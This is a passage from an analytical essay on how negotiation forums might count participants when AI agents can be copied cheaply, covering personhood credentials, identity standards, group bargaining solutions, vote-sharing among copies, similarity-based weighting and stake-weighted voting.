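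The forum would still have to carry out the fourth step. The public records would show that two agents have the same user, but a user may register several agents, and two instances of the same program have the same identifier. The system is meant to let anyone harmed by an agent find the person responsible, which requires every agent to have an owner. A headcount rule also requires that no owner be counted twice.

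#### Personhood credentials

A *personhood credential* proves that its holder is a real person without having to reveal who they are, and the issuer gives each person only one. The holder's software can combine a secret number in the credential with the forum's name to produce a tag. A credential always produces the same tag in a given forum, so the forum can easily spot a second registration. It produces a different tag in another forum, so the two forums can't match their tags to the same holder.

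Reid and colleagues recommend at most one root credential for each human, with a binding that lets others see when several agents have the same principal. They caution that the usual ways to stop people from opening several accounts, such as requiring official documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to scale. Private companies are also starting to check that users are human. In July, Meta introduced a Facebook badge for real people that relies on selfies (Smith, 2026, *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*).

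A forum might be able to reuse checks that others have already made. Reid and colleagues describe a Mastercard service, launched in Australia in January 2026, that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant and the banks can all see that an agent made the purchase. The banks already know who these customers are, but one customer can have several cards, so a forum that counted cards could count the same person more than once, just as it could if it counted logins.

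#### Registering operators

Operators are easier to register than agents because there are far fewer of them. *Deliberative Curation* suggests charging operators for registration and limiting how quickly they can add agents. But an operator may run agents for thousands of unrelated customers, and a forum that counts principals would have to rely on the operator to report which agents belong to which customer. The operator has a commercial reason not to check too carefully whether a large customer is posing as several small ones.

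Agents that people run on their own computers have no such operator to vouch for them. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's.

### Where the schemes fall short

Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of instances can each present the same credential at once to inflate the count in a vote or a reputation system. This works only if the forum counts logins or messages. If the forum carries out the fourth step properly, it counts a hundred instances with the same credential as one head. The instances could still have an advantage in the talks because they can follow many conversations at once, and they would get extra turns to propose if the forum allocated turns by connection.

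Special hardware can tie a credential to a single running instance. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. If the credential's secret key never leaves that environment, a copy of the agent on another machine can't use the key. Otsuka and colleagues say this makes copying more expensive but does not prove uniqueness, because the operator can set up the same environment on more machines. Each machine would need its own credential, so the head count still depends on how many credentials the issuer will give to one principal.

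Binding a credential to an instance is more useful when copies disagree. It establishes which one holds the vote, so a principal can't move it to a more obedient copy. The principal could still switch off the machine, so the forum would need a rule for what happens to the vote then.

#### Unique names and unique participants

There is no accepted test of whether two agents are really one. *Toward Web 4.0* lists the lack of a notion of uniqueness suited to agents among its open problems. Otsuka and colleagues call for research on lightweight ways to defend against Sybil attacks without requiring proof of personhood, which suggests that they found no adequate one.

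Many proposals use *decentralised identifiers*, which are names that anyone can create from a cryptographic key without asking a central registry. Each name is unique to one agent, but nothing stops an agent from holding several. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) adds a fingerprint of the model, a record of how the agent behaves, and a signed link to a responsible human. Its theorem on resistance to Sybil attacks and impersonation depends on stated cryptographic and system assumptions. Its threat model lets an attacker register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. Under those conditions, the fingerprint and behaviour record can show that an agent is what it claims to be, but a limit on the number of heads would probably have to come from the link to a human.

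That link can be hard to trace when agents delegate. A's agent may ask a second agent to negotiate, and the second may pass the job to a third. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which human authorised an action three or four steps down such a chain. A forum might then treat the third agent as an unrelated party. The forum could refuse any agent without a complete chain of signatures, but for now this would exclude many honest agents.

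#### Small influence that adds up

A forum could admit agents it can't verify and give each very little influence. *Deliberative Curation* does this with newcomers, whose votes have the minimum weight until they have built up a record. But the paper notes that small influences add up over thousands of identities. If a newcomer's vote counts for 1% of an established agent's, 5,000 newcomers have as much weight as 50 established agents, enough to outvote a group of 40. A low weight per identity is a useful protection only if something else limits the number of identities, such as the charges and rate limits the protocol suggests.

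### Official standards

Standards bodies are working on agent identity mainly so that systems can identify an agent and check what it may do. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and official documents as of April 2026 and rated only one approach ready for use. This approach issues a short-lived certificate to each running process. A headcount based only on these certificates would count every copy, because they are meant to tell instances apart. Each certificate names the domain that issued it, so a forum could group instances by domain, but one party could still have several domains.

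A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, comes closer to what a forum would need because it proposes credentials that identify both an agent and its owner. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the draft, its security section was still a placeholder. *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum blockchain standards that deal directly with AI agents had been finalized.

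In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, to software or to the boundaries of an organisation. The answer would determine whether firm A in the earlier example counts as twelve heads or one, although the paper was about security within businesses. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that also mentions a planned demonstration project. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis.

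Two NIST blog posts followed. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argued in August for a strong identity foundation for agents, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, discussed design principles in late October. Neither post is a standard, and a forum that wants to count principals still has no official scheme ready to apply.

Governments have the same difficulty with their own agents. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). Private and non-profit bodies are trying to fill the gap, including the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees an identification code for companies, and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards (McConvey, *Agents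 are going rogue*, 2026).

### Front people and shell companies

Even a perfect check that each credential belongs to a different person can't show that those people are acting for themselves. A party could pay someone to register an agent and follow the party's instructions. That person would pass the check because they are a separate person from the party.

Verification still makes cheating harder, because a party that can't use false identities has to find accomplices. In the earlier example of four parties dividing $1,000 equally by head, a second head raises a party's receipts from $250 to $400, so it can afford to pay a front person up to $150. But the forum would pay $200 of the $400 to the front person, who might keep it.

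Software reduces that risk, because once the front person has authorised an agent, the party needs no further cooperation if it controls the agent and the account the agent is paid into. Requiring the credential holder to approve the final settlement in person would give the front person another chance to back out and make a large number of fronts harder to manage. It would also take up some of the time that honest principals use an agent to save.

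Shell companies give fewer clues to who owns them. If each legal entity counts as one head, a party can create more heads by forming more companies, and an official identifier for each company would only confirm that they are different entities. The forum would need to know who ultimately controls them, which can be difficult to find out where companies need not disclose their owners. Ownership may also be divided. If A owns 60% of a company and B owns 40%, counting the company as part of A's bloc ignores B's interest, but counting it separately gives A extra influence.

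As with copies, a higher price for extra heads may not save the parties much money. If each of the four parties has one free head and can add shell companies at $50 each, there is an equilibrium in which every party forms three shell companies, and together they waste $600 of the $1,000. A price of $150 would deter them, but the price needed grows with the prize. If the parties were dividing $1 million, a second head would be worth $150,000, far more than a company usually costs to set up.

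### Privacy and the power of issuers

A principal may have good reasons to hide its identity. For example, a developer who wants to buy several neighbouring plots may use a different agent for each, because the owners would ask for more if they knew that one buyer needed them all. Verification could keep the developer's name private while revealing that the agents share a principal. A forum that counts principals would need this information in a vote among all the buyers and sellers, but the developer wants to keep it secret above all.

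Private tags protect less in a small group. With only four parties, the others may be able to work out who is behind a tag from what its agent asks for. Otsuka and colleagues describe another leak, which affects groups of any size. Cryptographic proofs can hide what is in a credential, but each check leaves a record that someone asked for verification, and when. Over time, these records could show which negotiations a company's agents took part in. Investigators need to link such records to trace wrongdoing, but privacy depends on keeping them unlinked. Otsuka and colleagues find that no current framework meets both needs.

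Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over the result. An issuer that takes part in the bargaining, or favours someone who does, could create extra credentials for its own side or withdraw other parties' credentials at a convenient moment. Suppose five parties have one vote each and B, C and D have agreed on a settlement. If the issuer cancels B's credential just before the vote, four voters remain and a majority is still three. C and D have only two votes, so the agreement fails, just as it did when A registered copies.

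Closing the list of heads before the talks would stop an issuer from cancelling a credential at the last minute, but not from refusing to issue one. Using several issuers would make it harder for any one of them to exclude a party. But if a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, and each gives one to every person, someone can collect all three and be counted three times. The issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, with some loss of privacy.

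An issuer can also exclude people without meaning to. Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict requirements filter agents by their owners' resources rather than by trustworthiness, since large companies have staff to manage credentials and hobbyists and small organisations do not. In a security system, this prevents some agents from connecting. Under a headcount rule, a small party with a real stake could lose its vote or its share because it could not meet the credential requirements.

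### Checking only some identities

Many of these burdens would be smaller if the forum had to check fewer participants. Conitzer proposed a way to do this in 2007. The forum first collects everyone's votes or bids under whatever names they choose. It then selects certain groups of votes or bids based on their content, and checks whether each one in a group came from a different participant. If not, it discards some of them. The aim is to check just enough that nobody gains by using several identities.

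In a majority vote between two options, the forum only needs to confirm that the leading option has more real supporters than its rival has votes. If the result is 600 to 400, it can stop checking once it has confirmed that 401 of the 600 votes came from different principals. The rival can't have more than 400 real supporters, so false votes among the unchecked votes can't change the winner. If the result is 100 to 1, confirming that two of the 100 votes came from different principals is enough to avoid the coin toss that a neutral false-name-proof rule would otherwise need.

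A close vote requires more checking. Suppose A registers three heads, B votes with it, and C, D and E vote the other way. A's side leads by four to three, so the forum has to check all four of that side's votes. It finds that three belong to A and discards two. The other side now leads by three to two, and the forum confirms that those three votes came from different parties.

Voters on the losing side often remain anonymous, as do many on the winning side of a lopsided vote. The forum therefore checks fewer identities, but it still needs issuers and credentials because every voter has to be able to prove its identity if asked.

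An equal split is less suited to partial checks, because every extra head takes money from the other parties, whatever the final count. The forum could instead investigate some parties at random and cancel all the heads of any party it catches. In the $1,000 example, a party with two heads gets $400 if it escapes and nothing if caught, so a 37.5% chance of detection is enough to make it no better off on average than with one head and $250. A party with very many heads could collect almost the whole $1,000, and deterring that takes a 75% chance of detection. Such a severe penalty would be hard to justify if the forum sometimes mistook two independent parties for one. An investigation that only confirms that each head belongs to a different person would still miss the front people.

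## Giving weight to groups or principals instead of agents

A forum that knows which agents act for the same principal can turn away all but one of them. It can also admit every agent, sort them into groups, give each group a weight, and divide that weight among the group's members. Suppose A, B and C are dividing $120, and A has four agents while B and C have one each. If the groups have equal weights, each group gets $40, and A's agents get $10 each. If A added a fifth agent, its agents would get $8 each and B and C would still get $40 each, so a new copy reduces only the shares of agents in its own group.

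Admitting the extra agents has some advantages over excluding them. A company can send one agent to negotiate the price and another to negotiate delivery without disadvantaging the other parties. A copy that has come to disagree with its maker keeps a small payment or a fraction of a vote. The same rule can cover groups that did not arise from copying, such as the member states of a federation.

### An equal share for each group

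Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, adapted the Nash bargaining solution to groups. Theirs is a weighted version that raises each gain in the product to the power 1/c, where c is the number of members in that bargainer's group:

(x₁ − d₁)^(1/c₁) × (x₂ − d₂)^(1/c₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ)^(1/cₙ)

The exponents within each group add up to one, so every group has the same bargaining power. A simple prize is a sum that the parties can divide however they like but lose if anyone refuses. If p groups bargain over such a prize, each group gets 1/p of it, and each member of a group with c members gets 1/(pc).

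When A has three agents and B has one, each of A's agents has an exponent of 1/3. If they all care about A's total, x, the product is x(1 − x) again and A gets half. If they keep separate accounts, each gets a sixth, and A still gets half. The two firms that could earn $30 and $10 without a deal would settle on $60 and $40 regardless of how many agents either one sent.

Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues show in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure* that several other ways of extending cooperative game theory to groups give the same answer in this kind of bargaining. They also prove that this solution is the only one that meets five conditions. Three are Nash's conditions other than symmetry. The other two require equal treatment of interchangeable members within a group, and equal totals for all groups when the prize is simple.

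These methods all treat the groups as equals and take the list of groups as given, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A party that could add a name to a list of bargainers may also be able to add a group.

### The penalty for joining forces

Giving groups equal weight discourages alliances as well as copying. Three unrelated parties dividing a prize get a third each. If two of them merge and the rule counts them as one group, they get a quarter each and the remaining party gets half.

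This is the Harsanyi paradox. Chae and Heidhues explain it as a loss of "rights to talk", because the merger leaves the two parties with one voice in the negotiation instead of two.

The paradox also gives a principal a reason to divide itself. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study groups whose members can leave and bargain alone. In a group of three facing B, each member gets a sixth of a simple prize. If one leaves, there are three groups, and the leaver gets a third. The two who stayed still get a sixth each, so the leaver's whole gain comes from B, whose share falls from a half to a third. If another member then leaves, there are four groups with a quarter each, and the original three together have three-quarters, the same as under a headcount.

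Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that members who keep switching whenever they gain from it always stop eventually. In this example, they stop only after breaking up completely. A group rule with free exit can therefore produce the same outcome as the headcount rule it was meant to replace.

Bergantiños and colleagues consider the paradox less of a problem when nobody can leave a group. They give the example of countries negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions, with each country treated as a group of local governments. A forum that verifies principals is in a similar position, as long as a principal can't pass off one of its agents as someone else's.

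#### When an alliance still pays

Bargaining as a group can benefit allies who can earn more together than alone, even without the other players. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which two players may team up against a third. Each of the two can earn 1 alone. If they can earn 2.5 as a pair, they expect 1.25 each when they bargain as a group and about 1.22 each when they bargain separately. If the pair can earn only 2, the same as their combined earnings alone, they expect 1.125 each as a group and about 1.135 each separately. The loss from bargaining as a group is largest when nobody gets anything without everyone's consent.

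Allies may also be able to avoid the penalty by not registering as a group. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* describes earlier work with Watanabe on parties that sign a contract to share their winnings but continue to make and answer offers individually. Three such parties dividing a dollar expect a third each, with or without the contract, because the contract doesn't reduce the number of bargainers.

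Cautious allies can even gain from a private contract. In Imai's example, one player's satisfaction is proportional to its money, and each of the other two has a satisfaction equal to the square root of its money. If they bargain separately under the Nash solution, the first player gets half the money and the other two get a quarter each. The two cautious players can then agree that one of them will receive an amount proportional to the square of whatever the pair wins. The square cancels the square root, so that player bargains as though it were not cautious. Nothing passes without that player's consent, and the pair's combined share rises to two-thirds. A principal could write the same incentives into the instructions of a single agent, and counting members would not reveal it.

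### Groups that gain weight with size

Instead of choosing between equal groups and equal heads, a forum could let a group's power grow with its size, but more slowly. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, show that a consistency condition and several others lead to a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to

c^α

where α is a constant of zero or more. If α is zero, all groups are equal, as in Chae and Heidhues's solution. If α is one, power is proportional to heads. When α is 1/2, a group of three has √3, or about 1.73, times the power of a group of one, so it gets 1.73/2.73 of a simple prize, or 63%.

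The table applies the formula to a group of three facing a group of one, and to a case where two of three equal parties merge. Before merging, those two have 67% between them under every value of α.

| α | Group of three against one | Same three, registered as separate groups | Two of three equal parties, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 63% | 75% | 59% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 67% |

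A recognised group can gain by adding copies unless α is zero, and by splitting into several groups unless α is one, so any value in between rewards both. At 1/2, a group that manages to register as two equal groups increases its power by 41%, and one that adds members also gains.

Cheap copies weaken the compromise further. Against an opponent with one head, a party needs nine heads to get 90% of the prize under a headcount and 81 if α is 1/2, but for software the extra 72 may cost very little. If every party copies, the compromise reduces the waste but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier $1,000 contest, the four parties would spend $375 on heads with α at 1/2, compared with $750 under a headcount.

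#### Keeping the right to talk

Vidal-Puga's solution to the Harsanyi paradox lets members keep their chances to propose when they join a group. In each round of his procedure, every group draws one of its members at random to make a proposal, and the rest of the group votes on it. If all the groups approve their own proposals, the procedure draws one of these to put to the other groups. Each proposal's chance of being drawn is proportional to the group's size, whereas an earlier version gave every group the same chance. A merged pair's proposal is therefore twice as likely to be drawn as a single party's, so if two of three equal parties merge, they keep their two-thirds share. Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the paper, reports that the paradox disappears for all convex games, in which a player adds more to a coalition the larger it is.

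Another of Vidal-Puga's examples shows the drawback. Two players divide a prize of 1 and get half each. When a third player, who contributes nothing to any coalition, joins the second player's group, the group's share rises to 8/12, of which the newcomer gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga compares this to a negotiator who says they have to check with their spouse, which may improve their position because the other side now has two people to convince. He thinks it reasonable that even a member who contributes nothing might add some bargaining power.

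That may be fair to a spouse, but a copy is also a member that contributes nothing. Two allied firms and one firm with a copy both form a group of two, so a rule based only on group size must treat them alike, and it either penalises the alliance or rewards the copy.

### A group's internal rules

These solutions assume each group's power. Sethi and Yoo (2024), in *Group bargaining*, derive it from a model of treaty negotiations. Two groups bargain over a fixed sum, and a deal takes effect only if enough members of each group approve it. In this model, a group's total share depends on the fraction of its members who must approve the deal, not on the group's size, and a higher fraction brings a larger share.

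A report from the Marriner S. Eccles Institute, *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining*, explains the result with a treaty between the United States and Canada. If a simple majority of the Senate were enough, Canada could offer a deal that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. A state that might be left out would have a reason to settle for less, so Canada could make the states compete with each other. Because a treaty actually needs two-thirds of the Senate, Canada has to satisfy 34 states, which limits this competition.

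The report's historical example is a 1944 treaty on river water. Mexico gave up some water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, in return for more water from the Colorado, which mostly supplied farmers in California. The chairman of the Senate committee that handled important parts of the negotiation came from Texas. But the treaty needed votes from 64 of the 96 senators, which made it harder for Mexico to win approval by pleasing a few states.

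Sethi and Yoo found that delegating negotiations to part of a group lowers the group's total share. Members outside the delegation know they can't influence the deal, so they accept worse terms. Larger groups also divide their share less equally, while a higher approval requirement makes the division more equal.

The conclusion about size depends on the model. In Sethi and Yoo (2020), two groups take turns making offers, and the smaller a group is, the more it can extract. Neither model supports the idea that a party gains by adding members to a group the other side already treats as a single bargainer. But giving every group the same formal weight is unlikely to produce equal results, because the groups can choose their own internal rules.

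Copies probably give a principal an advantage here. The members in Sethi and Yoo's model compete because each wants a larger payment for itself. If A's agents care only about A's total, B can't buy off two of them at the expense of the third, whatever A's internal voting rule. To get similar protection, a group of separate firms would have to require nearly unanimous approval. A would lose this advantage if it paid or assessed each agent by that agent's own results, since B could then offer one agent a good result in return for its vote.

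### Sharing a vote with one's copies

A forum can treat alliances and copies differently if it assigns weights before anyone joins a group. Each principal would start with a weight of one. A principal that made copies would have to split that weight with them, while principals that formed an alliance would add their weights. Two of three equal parties could merge and keep two-thirds of the prize, but a party with a hundred copies would still have a total weight of one.

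Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a rule of this kind for political rights. They consider a future in which some software has interests that matter morally. Because such minds could reproduce very quickly, they might soon outnumber humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to control taxes and property. An equal basic income for everyone might also fall below what a human needs to survive.

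Shulman and Bostrom propose testing any remedy by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict reproduction. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most duplicates. For example, a person who made duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them.

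In the earlier example of five parties voting by majority, A registered two copies and raised its power index from 1/5 to 3/5. If A's three agents had to share one vote, each would have a third of a vote, and A's index would stay at 1/5 as long as they voted together.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer this and their other propositions tentatively.

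For a bargaining forum, dividing votes among copies seems better than restricting copying. Most copies exist to do some work, and a limit on their number would block useful copies along with those made for the vote. Division works less well for payments that each recipient needs to live on. If a digital mind made 99 copies and divided a subsistence income with them, none of the hundred would have enough. Shulman and Bostrom's bond handles this case better, because it requires the maker to provide for the copies in advance.

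#### Copies with interests of their own

The main objection is that a copy may become a participant in its own right and still have only a fraction of a vote. This is hard to reconcile with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom endorse, which holds that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. A copy that has developed its own interests might be like B's agent in every respect except its origin, yet B's agent would have a whole vote and the copy only a third of one.

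A third of a vote can also carry no power. Suppose one of A's two copies turns against it. A then has two-thirds of a vote, the copy has one-third and the other four parties have one each, so a majority is anything above two and a half. Two of the other parties and the copy have only two and a third votes, while two of the other parties and A have two and two-thirds, a majority without the copy. The copy can therefore never change the result, and A has as much power as it had with a whole vote. If both copies turn against A, A and the two copies each have a power index of about 9%, compared with 19% for each of the other parties.

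Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not require identical treatment. In their example, a society might give copies made by illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds of a different origin, to reduce the incentive to make them. The other parties also have a claim, because if each copy had a whole vote, B would lose influence every time A bought more computing power, although B had done nothing and its interests had not changed.

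This is a good reason not to give every copy a vote when it is created, but a weaker reason to deny a vote forever to a copy that no longer serves its maker, since the copy did not choose how it came to exist. A forum could give a copy a full vote once it had become independent, but A might instruct a loyal copy to fake a disagreement. It would be safer to judge independence by who controls the copy than by the opinions it expresses. The forum could require that A no longer be able to instruct, replace or switch off the copy.

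Even that would leave some reward for copying. A copy that nobody controls may still have the aims A gave it, and in the earlier calculation for five parties, A gains from making two copies with full votes if each has more than a 20% chance of remaining loyal. A long wait before a copy qualified would reduce the gain, because A would have to pay for the copy in the meantime and could not be sure how it would vote. The wait would also leave a copy that really was independent without a proper vote.

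The objection has less force in a commercial negotiation today, because the agents represent firms and people, who keep their full weight however many agents they send. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. The objection would be much stronger if copies could own property or enter contracts for themselves, since a copy would then have something of its own to lose in a settlement.

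### Grouping agents by resemblance

All of this assumes that the forum knows which agents belong together. If it can't identify their principals, it could try to group agents that look alike. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposes similarity-based weights for collections that may contain near-duplicates, such as the tasks in an AI benchmark. Similar items share some of their weight, so duplicating one does not increase its influence much.

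*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the method to any measure of distance between items. Its main application is a news feed in which someone posts thousands of variations of the same message. If the feed shows every post equally often, an attacker can take over almost all of it by posting enough variations. Deleting duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because language models can produce variations that range from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments, with no clear point at which a duplicate becomes a new message.

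Their method avoids choosing a single cutoff between similar and different. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Pick a distance and connect every pair of items that are no further apart than that.
2. Put items in the same class if they are connected to each other and to exactly the same other items.
3. Give each class the same weight and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat this for every distance from zero up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

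Suppose A asks for a price of $60, B for $80 and C for $100, and the forum measures distance by the difference in price, capped at $10. Each party has a weight of one-third. A then registers a second agent that asks for $61. At distances below $1, the method treats A's two agents as separate, and together they have half of the total weight. At greater distances, it treats them as one class with a third of the weight. Averaged over distances up to $10, A's weight is 35%, compared with 50% under a headcount.

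Registering more copies gains A very little, because its agents with prices between $60 and $61 can never hold more than 40% of the total weight, however many there are. A can gain more by spreading out its agents' prices. An extra agent that asks for $65 raises A's total to about 42%, and one that asks for $50 raises it to 50%, because $50 is too far from $60 to be in the same class.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. The ceiling on the influence of a set of near-duplicates depends on how far apart they are, not on how many there are. But the ceiling also rises with the square of the number of other items. In a feed with 1,000 other posts, the formula guarantees nothing unless the distance between the duplicates is within about one two-millionth of the maximum distance. The method may work much better in practice, as it does in the price example, but the proof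 does not establish this.

#### When agreement looks like copying

A news feed can reasonably aim for variety, but a vote is supposed to measure agreement. Suppose 600 parties vote yes and 400 vote no. If the forum groups agents by their ballots, the yes votes form one class and the no votes another. The two classes get equal weight, so the result is a tie, much like the coin toss that Conitzer's false-name-proof rule would produce.

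Independent parties can lose weight in the same way when they make similar demands. If an unrelated party, D, joins A, B and C and asks for $60, as A does, it shares a class with A. A and D then each have a sixth of the weight, instead of the quarter they would have under a fair count of four parties. This resembles the Harsanyi paradox, although A and D have not formed an alliance.

Better measures of similarity can't fully solve this problem because, as Bara showed, identical reports may or may not be independent. Suppose a forum is trying to establish whether a supplier met its contract, and starts with no view either way. Two agents, each right 70% of the time, both report that it did. If one agent copied the other, the forum should be 70% confident that the report is true. If they investigated separately, it should be about 84.5% confident. A rule that uses only the reports gives the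 same confidence in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

A forum should sometimes count several reports from the same source as more than one report, because agents reading the same document can correct some of each other's mistakes. In Bara's experiments, agents running on one small language model estimated a company's revenue from short memos. Estimates from the study's calibration data imply that 16 reports on the same memo were worth about 1.2 independent ones. The figure would have been about 2.7 if the agents' reading errors had been independent of each other, but the errors were strongly correlated. A group of copies that advises on facts may therefore deserve slightly more weight than one agent. This does not apply when the group is claiming a share of money, since a second opinion about what A wants does not give A a larger claim.

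#### Choosing what to compare

The forum could compare something other than votes or demands. Berriaud and colleagues leave the measure of distance open, and point to research that links social media accounts by the web addresses they share or the times they are active. Their method has an advantage over banning accounts on such evidence, because it reduces the weight of accounts that look related, but never to zero. An honest party that happened to resemble another would lose part of its weight but could still take part.

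A party that knew the measure could change the traits the forum compared. A's agents could run on different models, use different wording and reply at different times of day. They could also disagree about terms that don't matter to A. If A cares only about the price, one agent could insist on delivery in March and another on delivery in June, and both could drop the point before the final vote. Berriaud and colleagues note that an attacker can escape their limit only by producing genuinely different messages. In a feed, that may dilute the message, but in a negotiation over many terms, A's agents can differ widely without giving up anything A cares about.

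A forum could reduce this problem by keeping the measure secret, but the measure determines how much weight each party has. Berriaud and colleagues argue that the choice of measure for news feeds should be transparent and agreed, because publishers' income may depend on it. Parties to a settlement have at least as strong a reason to insist on a transparent and agreed measure.

A can also imitate another party. In the three-price example, suppose A keeps one agent at $60 and registers nine more that ask for $80, the same as B. B's class still has a third of the weight, but A controls nine of its ten members, so B is left with one-thirtieth of the total. If the forum divides $120 by weight, A gets $76, C gets $40 and B gets $4. The same tactic in a news feed would only spread B's message more widely, but in bargaining the weight belongs to whoever controls the agent. Once the forum has fixed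 the weights, A can instruct the nine to vote for $60.

A new copy dilutes only its own group when the forum decides which group the copy belongs to. But if the forum groups agents by resemblance, A can choose which group to dilute by choosing which agents its copies resemble.

Bara proposes recording where each report came from instead of judging how similar it looks to others. In bargaining, the record would show who created each agent and on whose behalf. It can reveal a connection between two agents but can't prove there is none, and a party that wants its agents to look unrelated can leave the connection out. Honest parties may also need to show that their agents have different owners without revealing who the owners are, a problem Bara leaves open.

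## Giving weight to stake, and rules that count both stake and heads

A forum that can't tell which agents belong to the same party can still check how much each agent has put in. A party's *stake* is what it has committed or could lose, such as capital, shares or a debt claim. Starting another agent doesn't increase that stake. If A has $60 in a joint fund and runs three agents, a headcount rule gives each agent a full vote, while a rule that counts stake makes them divide the $60. The forum doesn't need to know that all three belong to A, because each dollar can count under only one name at a time.

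If the forum pays out in proportion to stake, an agent gains nothing by dividing its stake among several names. Suppose B and C have put in $30 each, A holds the other half of the total stake, and the fund earns $40. A gets $20, and it would get the same total if it used three names. The weighted Nash solution works the same way if each exponent is a share of the total stake, because the exponents of A's names add up to A's original exponent.

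Voting by stake removes most of the gain from copying, but not always all of it. If A splits its stake among several names that join coalitions together, its power index does not change, as with a vote shared among copies. But suppose five parties, including A, have three shares each and a proposal needs eight of the fifteen. With one name, A has an index of 20%. If it spreads its shares over three names that join separately, their indices add up to about 26%.

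This gain matters only where a party can make money from its voting power. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) distinguishes a party's influence over decisions from its ability to extract payment for its votes. Splitting may leave the party's influence unchanged, since the names still vote the same way. But it can raise the payment if others have to bargain with each name, or if the forum divides profits by a power index.

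### How the threshold changes the value of a split

The earlier example from Aziz and colleagues, in which a party lost power by splitting, is one of three that differ only in the threshold. In each example, three voters have two shares apiece, and one of them divides its shares between two names.

| Shares needed | Voter's index before the split | Combined index of its two names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
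| 5 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When a proposal needs all six shares, whoever joins last is pivotal. If one of three voters splits their shares between two identities, there are four equally necessary players instead of three, and that voter controls two of them.

When a proposal needs five shares to pass, the two undivided voters have four between them and need only one more. Either of the small names can supply it, so the two names compete to provide it. Each small name is pivotal only if it joins third and the other joins last, which happens in two of the 24 possible orders.

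When a proposal needs four, the undivided voters can pass it by themselves, and the small names can help pass it only if both join one undivided voter. Each small name is pivotal in four of the 24 orders, so together they are pivotal in a third of them, the same share the voter had before splitting.

Stake weighting gives no protection under unanimity. If a proposal needs every share, even the smallest holder has a veto, so counting shares is equivalent to counting heads. A forum that requires everyone's consent has to use stake elsewhere, for example in the exponents of a Nash solution or in the draw for who proposes next.

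A minimum stake per name limits the gain under unanimity but favours large holders. Suppose A has $600 in a fund, B has $300 and C has $100, and every name needs at least $100. With one name each, they all have an index of 1/3. If everyone splits as far as possible, there are ten names, and the indices become 60%, 30% and 10%, the same as their shares of the fund. C can't respond because it has only enough for one name. Unlike the copying contest, this costs the parties almost nothing, since they still own the money they spread over several names.

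### Limits on what splitting can gain

As noted earlier, splitting in two can at best double a party's index, and it nearly does so in a large group that requires unanimity. With three equal players, a second name raises a player's index by 50%, and with 99 it raises it by 98%. The possible loss is much larger, because Aziz and colleagues prove that a bad split can divide a party's index by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players.

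A party might not know which kind of split it is making. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This gives a bargaining forum little protection, because the problem is manageable when the weights are modest whole numbers. For example, a party with 100 shares has only 50 ways to divide them between two names, and a computer can try them all when there are only a handful of other parties.

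A large party can also do fairly well without calculating its best split. Gafni and colleagues consider voters with several votes, which can split, and voters with one vote, which can't. If there is only one large voter and it splits entirely into single votes, every name is identical, so its index equals its share of the votes. They prove that this is at least half of what its best split would bring.

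Their main result covers any number of large voters, each splitting however it likes. The combined Shapley-Shubik index of these voters is at most twice their combined share of the votes. They can reach that limit without splitting. For example, if a proposal needs 50 of 99 votes, a voter with 50 has all the power with barely more than half the votes. The bound applies to the large voters as a group, so one of them can still gain a lot at the expense of the others.

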